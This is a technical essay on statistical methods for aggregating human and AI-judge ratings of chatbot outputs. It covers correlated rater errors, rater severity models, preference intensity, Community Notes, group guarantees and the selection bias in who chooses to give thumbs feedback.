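### Modelling the dependence between raters

For questions of fact, a developer can try to estimate which raters tend to err together and adjust their weights. Suppose two raters are each right 70% of the time, but one always copies the other. Both approve an output, and a third, independent rater who is right 80% of the time disapproves. Treating all three as independent gives a 58% probability that the output is sound. Counting the first two as one rater gives 37%, so the output is probably unsound.

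The aggregator that Balasubramanian and colleagues propose handles partial copying as well. It uses an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. If J_j is 1 when judge j says yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the right answer y, is proportional to

exp(sum of h_j × J_j over judges + sum of W_jk × J_j × J_k over pairs of judges).

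The number h_j is judge j's own tendency to say yes when the right answer is y. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to say yes together, and zero if neither judge's vote affects the other's probability of saying yes once the remaining votes are fixed.

If the couplings between raters are the same whichever answer is right, they cancel in the comparison of the two answers, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for redundancy. If the couplings depend on which answer is right, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence, so the best rule also uses pairs of votes.

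Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring such patterns can substantially raise the error rate, even with unlimited judges. In an example that fits one of their theorems, half of all outputs are toxic. On four-fifths of the toxic outputs, 95% of judges say "toxic", but on the other fifth only 5% do. On harmless outputs, 30% say "toxic". An individual judge is therefore right 77% of the time on toxic outputs and 70% on harmless ones. A weighted vote that assumes independence misses a fifth of the toxic outputs, so it is wrong 10% of the time overall. The best rule labels an output toxic when judges nearly all agree, whichever way they vote, and its error rate approaches zero as judges are added. But using this rule requires knowing which kind of output makes judges vote alike.

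The researchers tested the method with ten language models as judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate. They fitted the statistical models without the correct labels, then used those labels to measure accuracy.

| | Passage relevance | Toxicity | Summary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 70% | 56% |
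| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 69% | 74% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both answers | 90% | 78% | 81% |
| Ising model, couplings depend on the answer | 91% | 79% | 80% |

The method beats the weighted vote by 6 to 10 percentage points, which is enough to matter in practice. But the "right" answer in the toxicity task is whatever at least half of the human annotators said, so the experiment can't show whether the method corrects errors that most people share.

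Like Dawid-Skene, the method needs many items that the same judges have all rated, which is rare in thumbs data. It also has far more to estimate, because each pair of judges has its own coupling. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their guarantees cover the ideal rule, not the approximate algorithm that estimates it from data.

### Asking raters to predict other raters

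Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed another approach in 2017. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular one.

Suppose a chatbot states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60% of raters approve. Those who approve expect 85% of the others to agree. The other 40% know that the capital is Canberra and that Sydney is a common mistake, so they expect 70% to approve. The average prediction is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%. Actual approval is only 60%, so the method rejects the claim even though most raters approved it.

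To see why this can work, suppose that 90% of people would approve a claim of this kind if it were true and 60% if it were false. Raters know both figures but aren't sure whether the claim is true, so each predicts an approval rate between 60% and 90%, and the average prediction falls in that range too. Actual approval is therefore above the average prediction if the claim is true and below it if the claim is false, even when the majority is wrong.

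The "surprisingly popular" method depends on at least some raters knowing how often people fall for a given kind of mistake. If nobody realises that a flattering answer has fooled them, their predictions won't reveal it. The method can also go wrong when raters differ only in taste. If 60% of people enjoy a joke but everyone predicts that 70% will, disapproval is more common than predicted, so the method rejects a joke that most people enjoyed.

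Some researchers apply the same idea to language models by using past votes to estimate how one model's answer predicts another's. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that accurate estimates require a lot of data and may fail when the mix of questions changes. They also note that this method still assumes the models err independently given the right answer.

### Recruiting from separate groups

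A developer can also reduce correlation before collecting ratings. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.05 between raters from the same country and zero between raters from different countries. If 1,000 raters are split equally among countries, with k from each, the effective number of raters is 1,000 / [1 + (k − 1) × 0.05].

| Countries | Raters from each | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 |
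| 10 | 100 | 168 |
| 100 | 10 | 690 |

Spreading the ratings across more countries is often cheaper than hiring more people from the same place, because the developer pays for the same number of ratings in every row. But it removes only the errors that differ between countries. If raters from different countries also have an error correlation of 0.02, perhaps because they all read the same instructions, the effective number in the last row falls from 690 to 47, and recruiting more raters cannot raise it above 50.

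Groups of raters whose errors tend to cancel are even better than independent raters. With a correlation of −0.05, ten raters are worth 18 independent ones. Pivato suggests that exposing people to opposing opinions can produce such negative correlations, which is one argument for a free press and for trials in which each side presents its own case. For political claims, a developer might recruit raters from rival parties. But Pivato warns that the correlation within each party could outweigh the benefit.

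Sampling equal numbers from each group also changes whose interests the average represents. If one country has 80% of the affected people, its ratings should still get 80% of the weight in the average.

### Measuring the correlation

The correlation of 0.05 in these examples is an illustration, not an estimate for human raters. Results from language-model judges can't provide that estimate, because those models may share training data and designs in ways that people don't.

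The correlation between people's errors would be fairly simple to measure for questions of fact. A developer could ask 100 people to rate each of several hundred outputs that it already knows to be false. Suppose average approval is 30%. If errors were independent, the outputs' approval rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 15 points, the variance is 10.7 times as large as independence predicts. This ratio equals 1 + 99ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so ρ is about 0.10, and even an unlimited number of raters would provide only as much information as about ten independent ones.

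Some of that variation would arise because some false claims are harder to spot than others. This still counts as shared error for a developer who doesn't know how deceptive a new output is, but it doesn't show that raters copied one another or used the same source.

The study should cover outputs that are sound separately and repeat the measurement for each subject area, since raters' errors may be correlated in medicine even if they are independent in arithmetic. For ratings of personal benefit, researchers would need to know what each person gained or lost.

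### What ratings alone cannot reveal

Correlated errors can show up in the ratings as too little disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two will dissent 61% of the time. If a panel splits much less often than this, its members may be making the same errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit", but caution that easy questions and unequal skill can also produce one.

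When raters agree more often than independent raters would, the extra agreement doesn't show whether their shared verdicts are right. Suppose ten raters judge 95% of outputs independently, each with 70% accuracy, and all ten misjudge the other 5%. They will be unanimous on about 8% of outputs, compared with 3% if they judged every output independently, and about 65% of their unanimous verdicts will be wrong. If all ten instead judged that 5% correctly, they would be unanimous equally often, but nearly all of their unanimous verdicts would be right.

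No correction can detect an error that affects all raters equally on a given output. If everyone overrates a flattering answer by the same amount, its ratings match those of an accurately rated answer that is more beneficial by that amount. Ratings also can't reveal harm to people who never rate. When two groups disagree, ratings can't show which is mistaken unless one assumes that the larger or more consistent group is right.

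To find these errors, a developer needs information from outside the ratings, such as verified answers, later outcomes or surveys of the people left out. If experts examine just 100 randomly chosen outputs that raters approved unanimously and find nothing wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such outputs are bad. Experts who rely on the same sources as the raters may miss the same mistakes.

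## Whether differences in standards and intensity can be corrected

Developers can't use ratings to detect an error that all raters share, but they can detect differences in standards if they know which ratings came from the same person. Without that information, an output can have a higher approval rate than another that both lenient and strict raters like more, because a larger share of its ratings came from lenient raters.

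| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among lenient raters | 70% | 80% |
| Approval among strict raters | 20% | 30% |
| Share of the output's raters who are lenient | 80% | 20% |
| Overall approval | 60% | 40% |

C's overall rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and D's is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. C leads by 20 points, although both kinds of rater approve D more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not reverse C's lead.

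Assigning outputs to raters at random would solve the problem. If half of each output's raters were lenient, C would get 45% and D 55%. Developers can do this with paid annotators, but ordinary users rate the answers to their own questions.

### Separating leniency from quality

The usual remedy is a statistical model with one term for the output's quality and another for the rater's severity. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which education researchers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of an exam question. For thumbs ratings, it becomes

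log-odds that person i approves output a = q_a − s_i,

where q_a is the quality of the output and s_i is the severity of the rater. This model fits the table exactly. Moving from C to D adds 0.54 to the log-odds for both kinds of rater, and moving from a lenient rater to a strict one subtracts 2.23 for both outputs.

The model needs several ratings from each person. To see why, consider people who rate both outputs and approve only one. For any such person, the probability of approving only D, divided by the probability of approving only C, is

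e^(q_D − s_i) / e^(q_C − s_i) = e^(q_D − q_C).

Comparing C and D within each rater removes the effect of the rater's severity. Among lenient raters, 80% × 30% = 24% approve only D and 70% × 20% = 14% approve only C. Among strict raters, 30% × 80% = 24% approve only D and 20% × 70% = 14% approve only C. D therefore wins by 24 to 14 whatever the mix of raters. The comparison uses only people who rated both outputs and approved exactly one.

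Even if nobody rates both C and D, the model can compare them through a third output that some people rate alongside C and others rate alongside D.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version of the model with extra terms for surveys that ask several questions on a graded scale. Their data come from 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness. The scale was based on 70 of those comments, each annotated more than 200 times, so many people had judged the same comments. They then placed nine language models on the human scale and found that the models differed systematically from people in severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same kind of statistical model to ratings of summaries.

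Correcting for severity does not correct for intensity. In the running example, everyone already uses the same threshold, and more people approve only A than approve only B. The Rasch model therefore still ranks A first, although A does net harm.

The model also assumes that a strict annotator is equally strict about everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic and that standard models ignore the order in which annotators give their ratings. An annotator might become harsher after reading fifty poor answers in a row.

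### When a low approval rate reflects harm

Someone who disapproves of nearly every response may have high standards or may be getting bad responses. Suppose Swahili-speaking users approve 30% of the responses they receive and English-speaking users approve 80%. If nobody rates responses in both languages, the ratings can't show whether the Swahili responses are worse or the Swahili speakers are stricter. A model that estimates both response quality and rater strictness would predict exactly the same ratings if both estimates were raised by the same amount for Swahili.

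Software that fits these models often penalizes large values, which will split the gap between the two explanations without any evidence for that split. A developer who trusts this split may conclude that the Swahili responses are better than they are.

The problem can remain when people rate the same outputs. The "strict" raters of C and D might have the same standards as everyone else but gain less from both. The model's ranking of D above C would still be correct, but a developer who attributed the low approval to strictness would miss that both outputs fail most of these people.

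An output that harms one group in particular is easier to detect, because that group will rate it lower than the group's usual severity predicts. Sachdeva and Boudol look for such patterns by adding terms for particular combinations, such as one language model rating comments about one identity group. A developer could use the same method to check whether older users rate medical advice unusually low. The result would show where to investigate, but not whether the advice was harmful or the raters were prejudiced against it.

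One test is to have Swahili speakers who read English and other English readers rate the same English outputs, chosen because they should be equally useful to everyone, such as correct answers with clumsy formatting. If the Swahili speakers approve fewer, they are probably stricter. If they approve just as many, their low ratings of Swahili responses more likely reflect worse service.

### Several comparisons from the same person

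Repeated judgements can also give some information about intensity. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study this for pairwise comparisons in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They divide users into types with different benefits and aim for the highest average benefit. They prove that anonymous comparisons can't in general identify it.

Developers can estimate how much people differ by having each person compare outputs y and z twice. Suppose half of all answers favour y. If everyone is equally likely to choose either output, 25% of people will choose y twice. If half the population always chooses y and the other half never does, 50% will choose y twice. In general, the variance in people's probabilities of choosing y is the share of people who choose y twice minus the square of the overall share of answers for y.

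Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO, which trains a chatbot directly on comparisons. A separate model uses people's answers to different questions to estimate how often they would repeat a choice, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

The correction is approximate and can't always identify the better output. In an earlier example, 18.7% of people gain 1 from output a and nothing from the alternatives, while everyone else gains 0.1 from the alternatives and nothing from a. Comparisons between a and any one alternative split 50–50, and if each person made the comparison twice, about 31% would choose a both times. Both figures would be the same if 18.7% of people gained 1 from that alternative and everyone else gained 0.1 from a, but output a would then be the worse one. Having each person compare the two outputs a third time would distinguish the cases, since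 about 23% would choose a all three times in the first case and 19% in the second.

If one person of every type judges each pair, a stronger guarantee is possible. Let d_u be the difference in benefit between y and z for type u, in units where the log-odds of preferring y equal d_u. Then

(probability that all types choose y) / (probability that all types choose z) = e^(sum of d_u).

The sum of the types' differences in benefit is the number of types times the average difference, so we can infer the average from how often all types choose each option. Suppose there are three equally common types, where two get 1.2 more benefit each from z and one gets 3 more from y. Pooled comparisons favour z by 53% to 47%, but y gives more total benefit. All three types choose y on 5.1% of occasions and z on 2.8%, so the unanimous verdicts correctly favour y.

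This method discards the other 92% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss function that trains the chatbot directly can use cases of disagreement and still guarantee the right result. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

They tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user who cared only about length.

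| Agreement with true average benefit | Anonymous labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Chatbot trained with DPO or its modified version | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gains are modest, and the comparison is biased towards the new method. For each pair of responses, the researchers kept drawing labels until all three types agreed, so the unanimous dataset would need far more human judgements than the anonymous one.

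In principle, the same reasoning works for thumbs ratings. If each person's log-odds of approval equal their benefit minus their threshold, the ratio of unanimous approvals to unanimous disapprovals depends on the total benefit minus the total of the thresholds. The thresholds are the same for every output, so they don't affect the ranking. The method would therefore correct for differences in both standards and intensity. Like the earlier argument about random noise, though, it works only if people become more consistent as their stakes rise.

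### Asking for a grade instead of a thumb

Developers could ask people how much an output helped or harmed them. On a scale from −3 to +3, honest answers would give the correct averages, −0.6 for A and +0.8 for B. But people also differ in how they use a scale. If the 40 people harmed by A dislike giving extreme answers and report −1 instead of −3, A's average becomes +0.2 and A appears to do net good.

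*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* tests how much a better aggregation method can extract from ratings on different scales. 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers used some people's answers to predict the whole distribution of answers among 19 others. They compared simple averaging, adjusted towards typical answers, with a neural network that could learn how each person's answers related to the group's.

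| Scale | People the network needs to match averaging with 18 |
|---|---|
| Two points | about 17 |
| Five points | about 10 |
| Eleven points | about 8 |

The network does better than averaging because it uses information that averaging ignores. To predict the share of answers at or below −2, averaging uses only whether each answer is at or below −2. The network can also account for the fact that a −5 means less from someone who often gives −5 than from someone who rarely does. Thumbs ratings lack this finer detail, so the gain almost disappears.

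*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* does not show that correcting for leniency is pointless with binary ratings. Everyone in the study answered every question, so no question could have an unusually lenient group of raters, as C did. The results also concern attitudes, such as how comfortable people are discussing politics with relatives, rather than AI outputs. The network also needs training data. In the researchers' example with a five-point scale and 10,000 questions, it reduces the total number of answers needed from 200,000 to 160,000.

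Graded answers can improve comparisons too. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* converts answers such as "slightly better" into numbers, for instance a 60% preference. If these numbers equal the true probability of preference on average, finer answers provably lower the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily it can fit random noise. In experiments, finer answers also produced reward models that performed better on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. But the method only gives a more precise estimate of how likely people are to prefer a response, not of how much they gain from it.

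A scale with more grades doesn't always provide more information. The designers of the hate speech survey reduced several five-point questions, including one about genocide, to yes or no because people didn't use the middle grades consistently. People may also exaggerate their grades to sway the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that people gain nothing by exaggerating if a developer reduces their reports to a yes-or-no vote on each decision, though this also discards how strongly they feel.

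### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide range can be a sign that people disagree about the output. Developers can then choose outputs that score acceptably even at the low end of the range, which gives up some average benefit for protection against bad outcomes.

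The range is hard to estimate from anonymous data. A 50–50 split between two responses could mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that estimators that minimise a loss over the data, as most practical methods do, can't reliably recover the variance in people's preferences from anonymous comparisons. The predicted range may still be a useful warning, but it depends partly on the model's assumptions.

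For thumbs ratings of a single output, predicting the distribution of judgements adds nothing to predicting the approval rate. If 60% approve, the other 40% disapprove. To learn more, developers would need to know who gave each rating or ask for graded ratings.

### Rewarding agreement across opposed groups

Another response to disagreement is to stop aiming for average benefit and look for outputs that opposed groups both accept. The best-known example is Community Notes, which decides which user-written notes X displays under posts. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives its central formula:

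predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

The terms work as follows.

- μ is the general level of ratings, which run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful".
- i_u is the leniency of rater u.
- i_n is the helpfulness of note n, which determines whether X displays it.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from the ratings. It often resembles a political left–right scale. The product is positive when rater and note are on the same side.

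The algorithm chooses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty of 0.15 on the squares of i_u and i_n and 0.03 on the squares of f_u and f_n. Because of the smaller penalty, the algorithm favors shared politics over helpfulness when either could explain a high rating. A note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below. Otherwise it needs more ratings.

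Suppose 80 raters are on the left (f_u = 1) and 20 are on the right (f_u = −1), all equally lenient. If we ignore the penalties, the best fit sets i_n to the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, minus μ.

| | Note E | Note F |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the left | 100% | 75% |
| Approval on the right | 20% | 85% |
| Overall approval | 84% | 77% |
| Midpoint of the two sides | 60% | 80% |

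E has more approval than F, but the algorithm ranks F higher. If μ is 0.5, a note needs a midpoint of at least 90% to qualify as helpful, so each side's approval must be at least 80%. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, contrasts this with majority voting, which would select whatever the largest group favours.

This rule replaces average welfare with a measure that gives both sides equal weight, whatever their size, and ignores intensity. That is reasonable when the question is factual and partisanship distorts people's answers, but harder to defend when the two sides have different interests. If E were a bus guide that helped every city resident but few people in the countryside, and everyone had the same amount at stake, E would do more good than F. The algorithm would treat the city residents' benefit as bias, just as a severity model can treat real harm as strictness.

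The algorithm also uses only one scale of disagreement, which *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains as a way to avoid overfitting. People who agree about politics may still be divided by age or religion. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a version with two scales to data from June 2026. For raters and notes with few ratings, every estimated term stays close to zero, so the method provides little information about a chatbot response that only one user has rated.

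Developers can apply the approach to AI outputs that many people see. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares how raters on the left, in the centre and on the right judged AI-written and human-written notes on X, and reports that the AI-written notes received higher helpfulness ratings.

### Guarantees for each group

A chatbot that can give different people different answers doesn't always need a compromise. Suppose half of all users gain 1 from one response and nothing from another, and the other half gain the reverse. Giving everyone the same one of these responses produces an average benefit of 0.5, but giving each group the one it prefers raises the average to 1.

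*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to win or tie against every rival in majority comparisons. The extended method keeps a separate set of output probabilities for each group. When a user compares two responses, the method updates the probabilities for every group that user belongs to. It then answers each user from a weighted mixture of their groups' probabilities.

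With enough comparisons, the method gives all groups at once, including overlapping ones, at least a fixed fraction of the average benefit that the best single policy for each group would provide. Nash learning guarantees the same fraction for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the limit on moving away from the base model allows the chatbot to give it, the group gets almost all of that benefit.

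Each person needs to make only one comparison, but small groups require many participants. A group that makes up 1% of the population needs about ten times as many comparisons overall as one that makes up 10% to reach the same accuracy.

The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing different personas. They used the ratings to simulate comparisons and then to measure benefit. The table shows the loss factor for the worst-served group, where 1 means no loss compared with that group's best single policy.

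| | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based training | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, training on everyone's pooled comparisons served the worst-off group less well than choosing at random would have. This is good evidence that an average can hide losses to particular groups, although the researchers deliberately included some groups with unusual tastes.

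The guarantee covers comparisons and requires developers to know who belongs to which group. It counts only benefits to the user, so it can't help the recipients of a misleading sales letter. It could also make matters worse if a group prefers responses that harm its members, since the chatbot would learn to give that group more of them.

When everyone must live with the same decision, developers can instead maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this when a person's benefit is a weighted sum of an output's features. In the running example, a rule that nobody may lose more than 2 would exclude A, under which 40 people lose 3 each. This approach requires estimates of each person's gains and losses, which thumbs ratings don't provide.

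### What a society would consent to

Developers may also want to know which outputs are acceptable, rather than which is best. Dong and colleagues give three reasons for a society to withhold consent from an option: too few people approve it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

Their preferred rule for the first two reasons is the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. A group of people can block an option if none of them approves it and

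(size of the group) / (number of people who approve the option) > 1 − (share of options that everyone in the group prefers to it).

If 80 people approve an option and the other 20 disapprove, the ratio of disapprovers to approvers is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 can block the option if they all prefer more than 75% of the available options to it. A minority of s people out of n can therefore exclude up to s/(n − s) of the options. If more people disapprove than approve, the ratio is above 1 and they can always block the option, so no option passes without at least 50% approval.

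The rule needs people's rankings of the options as well as their thumbs ratings. An added step, based on majority comparisons, is meant to address the third reason. If at least one option has everyone's approval, this step removes every option that anyone disapproves of.

One study tested several rules on 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold accepted at least one response that a minority could have blocked under a proportional veto. A rule based on average utility did so in 12 cases. A veto rule without approval weighting protected minorities but accepted a response with less than 50% approval in 52 cases. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both problems, as its definition guarantees.

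These figures show that the conflicts occur in practice, but the "utilities" in this test don't measure how much welfare anyone gained or lost, because people gave only rankings and objections. Leaving a response unmarked is also a weaker endorsement than pressing thumbs-up.

The criterion is now collective consent instead of average welfare, and the two can conflict. Suppose A and B are the only options. The 40 people who lose from A all prefer B, which is half of the options. Since 40/60 is greater than 1 − 1/2, they can block A. The 55 people who lose from B outnumber the 45 who gain, so they can block B. The rule rejects both options, although B does more good than harm. A developer who cares about both criteria could use the consent rule to decide which outputs are acceptable and then choose the one with the highest estimated average benefit, but in this case no output would be acceptable.

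## Who gives ratings, and whether the choice to rate carries information

Every method so far uses ratings that people chose to give, and most users give none. This might help if people rate mainly when they have a lot at stake, because the choice to rate then carries some of the information about intensity that a thumbs-up leaves out. But if people rate for reasons unrelated to how much they gained or lost, the approval rate among raters can be far from the approval rate among all users.

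### How few people rate, and who they are

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding chatbot that Google's own developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations received any rating. The researchers attribute this to people having little motivation to interrupt their work. Meta's users gave hearts to an even smaller share of messages, about 0.1%.

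Less is known about who rates. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 76% of whom said they had used the thumbs buttons. That share is far higher than Google's logs would suggest, but it includes anyone who had ever rated anything, and many respondents came from AI forums or a paid survey site. Over three quarters of respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the buttons. Among 78 people who had never given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could (35%).

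Sharma and colleagues warn that people who rate Claude's responses are self-selected and may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly. Users' written reactions, by contrast, appear to be mostly negative. In the Google data, about 7% of messages expressed a negative reaction to the previous reply and 1% a positive one, according to an automated classifier that agreed with human judges three quarters of the time. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also finds that positive feedback is rare in two public collections of chats, while negative feedback is frequent later in conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often leave without comment.

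### Why voluntary voting can favour the better option

*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) gives the strongest argument that the choice to take part is informative. Krishna and Morgan study an election between two options in which voting is voluntary and takes time or effort. They prove that in a large electorate, the option with the higher total welfare almost surely wins a simple majority.

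Suppose a share λ of n people prefer output X and the rest prefer output Y. Let v be the amount a person gains if their preferred output wins, and P the probability that one extra vote for it changes the result. A person votes if v × P is greater than their cost of voting. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a person votes with probability v × P, so the expected numbers of votes are

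- n × λ × v_X × P_X for X
- n × (1 − λ) × v_Y × P_Y for Y,

where v_X and v_Y are the average stakes on each side. If P_X and P_Y were equal, the votes would be proportional to each side's total stake, and the majority would favour the output with higher welfare.

P_X and P_Y usually differ, because an extra vote is more likely to matter for the side that expects to lose. This underdog effect narrows the lead of the side with the higher total stake but can't reverse it. Suppose X had the higher total stake but expected fewer votes. P_X would then be greater than P_Y, and with both the higher stake and the higher probability, X would expect more votes, which is a contradiction.

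In Krishna and Morgan's example, 90% of people prefer one option and 10% prefer the other, but the minority cares at least nine times as much. The minority then votes at a rate at least nine times as high, and its option wins. (At exactly nine times, the total stakes are equal and neither option is better.) If the minority cares 12 times as much, the underdog effect keeps its turnout rate between 9 and 12 times the majority's. If that rate is ten times the majority's and 1% of the majority votes, a population of 100,000 would cast 1,000 votes for the minority's option and 900 for the majority's.

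As the electorate grows, the share of people who vote falls towards zero, but the number who vote keeps rising, so chance matters less. The burden of voting doesn't have to be uniformly distributed across people. In a large election, only people with a very low burden vote, and any smooth distribution is roughly uniform over a small enough range near zero.

The argument needs several assumptions.

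- Everyone affected can vote, and knows how much they stand to gain or lose.
- The cost of voting is unrelated to which side a person is on or how much they have at stake.
- People vote only to change the result, and correctly estimate their chance of doing so.
- One person's preferences are independent of another's, once the overall share on each side is fixed.

The result also depends on how the size of the electorate varies. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015), the published version, allows much more uncertainty about the number of voters and shows that the option with lower welfare can win unless the distributions meet certain conditions.

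Uncertainty about other people's views also weakens the result. In one of the 2012 draft's examples, supporters of Y have four times as much at stake as supporters of X, and the share who support X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Y's supporters then turn out at only twice the rate of X's, so X wins whenever its support is above 67%, although it is the better option only above 80%. Voluntary voting picks the wrong option about 13% of the time, compared with 30% if everyone had to vote. The draft's guarantee for this case applies only as the uncertainty approaches zero.

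### Whether pressing a thumb is like voting

The theorem applies directly to pairwise comparisons. It also applies to thumbs ratings of a single output if approval thresholds are zero and the developer shows the output only when most ratings are positive, because the developer is then choosing between showing the output and showing nothing.

But users who rate an answer probably aren't doing Krishna and Morgan's calculation. Suppose a click takes two seconds, which are worth one cent to someone who values their time at $18 an hour. If the click has a one-in-a-million chance of changing what the chatbot does, it is worth making only for someone who would gain more than $10,000 from the change. The developer also doesn't tell users what decision their ratings will affect, and someone whose problem is already over may gain nothing from a better answer next time.

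Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 152 users why they had last sent written feedback, and the most common main reason was to contribute to AI development. People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may have different motives, but a wish to help build AI probably depends more on a person's interest in the technology than on how much one answer helped or hurt them. If someone doesn't know the buttons exist, the lack of a rating is no evidence of how much the answer mattered to them.

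The reassuring conclusion could still hold without the calculation if people's probability of rating rises in proportion to how much they gain or lose, perhaps because they feel grateful or angry. Suppose a person's chance of rating is 1% for each unit of benefit or harm, and the developer shows each output from the running example to 100,000 people.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 600 | 1,350 |
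| Thumbs-down | 1,200 | 550 |
| Approval rate | 33% | 71% |
| Thumbs-up minus thumbs-down, per 100 people shown | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Average welfare | −0.6 | +0.8 |

The ratings now correctly rank B first, but the approval rate is still the wrong score to use. If one output benefits everyone by 1, and another benefits 90% of people by 5 and harms the rest by 1, the first gets 100% approval and the second 98%, although the second does more than four times as much good. Subtracting thumbs-down from thumbs-up and dividing by the number of people shown the output gives the right order, because it also accounts for how many people didn't rate.

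Developers who rely on this effect shouldn't also raise the cutoff to allow for large harms. The break-even approval rate for A is 75% when everyone rates, but 50% when people's chance of rating is proportional to their stakes. Under Krishna and Morgan's assumptions, a two-thirds majority rule gives opponents' welfare four times the weight of supporters'. Each vote against cancels two votes in favour, which also makes it about twice as likely to change the result, so more opponents vote. By the same reasoning, a 75% cutoff would give harms nine times the weight of benefits.

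### When silence has other causes

The ratings for output A have another possible explanation. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 and 40% lose 1, but those who lose are three times as likely to click, only because complaining is a relief. Out of 100,000 people, 600 again press thumbs-up and 1,200 press thumbs-down. Average welfare is now +0.2 instead of −0.6, but the ratings are the same in both cases.

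If a share p of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users rate with probabilities r₊ and r₋, then

observed odds of approval = p/(1 − p) × r₊/r₋.

In the table, 80% of users are satisfied in every row, and their welfare is the same throughout.

| Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 50% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 94% |

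The formula also covers comparisons, with the supporters of each output in place of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

If the ratio r₊/r₋ is the same for every output, approval rates are wrong but still rank the outputs correctly. But the ratio probably varies between uses. A programmer whose code works may leave to run it, while one whose code fails may stay to argue. In Google's data, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones, so frustrated users had more chances to press a button. Suppose a coding answer satisfies 70% of users, but they rate it a quarter as often as the dissatisfied users do. The answer gets 37% approval. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate a small-talk reply that satisfies 60% of users, it gets 60% approval and ranks higher than the coding answer.

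Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias that arises when satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at different rates. If half of all users are satisfied and they are just 10% more likely to rate than the others, observed approval approaches 52.4% as ratings accumulate, not 50%. Even a million such ratings would typically give no more accurate an estimate than a random survey of about 440 users. And when only 0.6% of users rate, the ratings alone provide almost no information about the rest. If 80% of those ratings are positive, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.9%.

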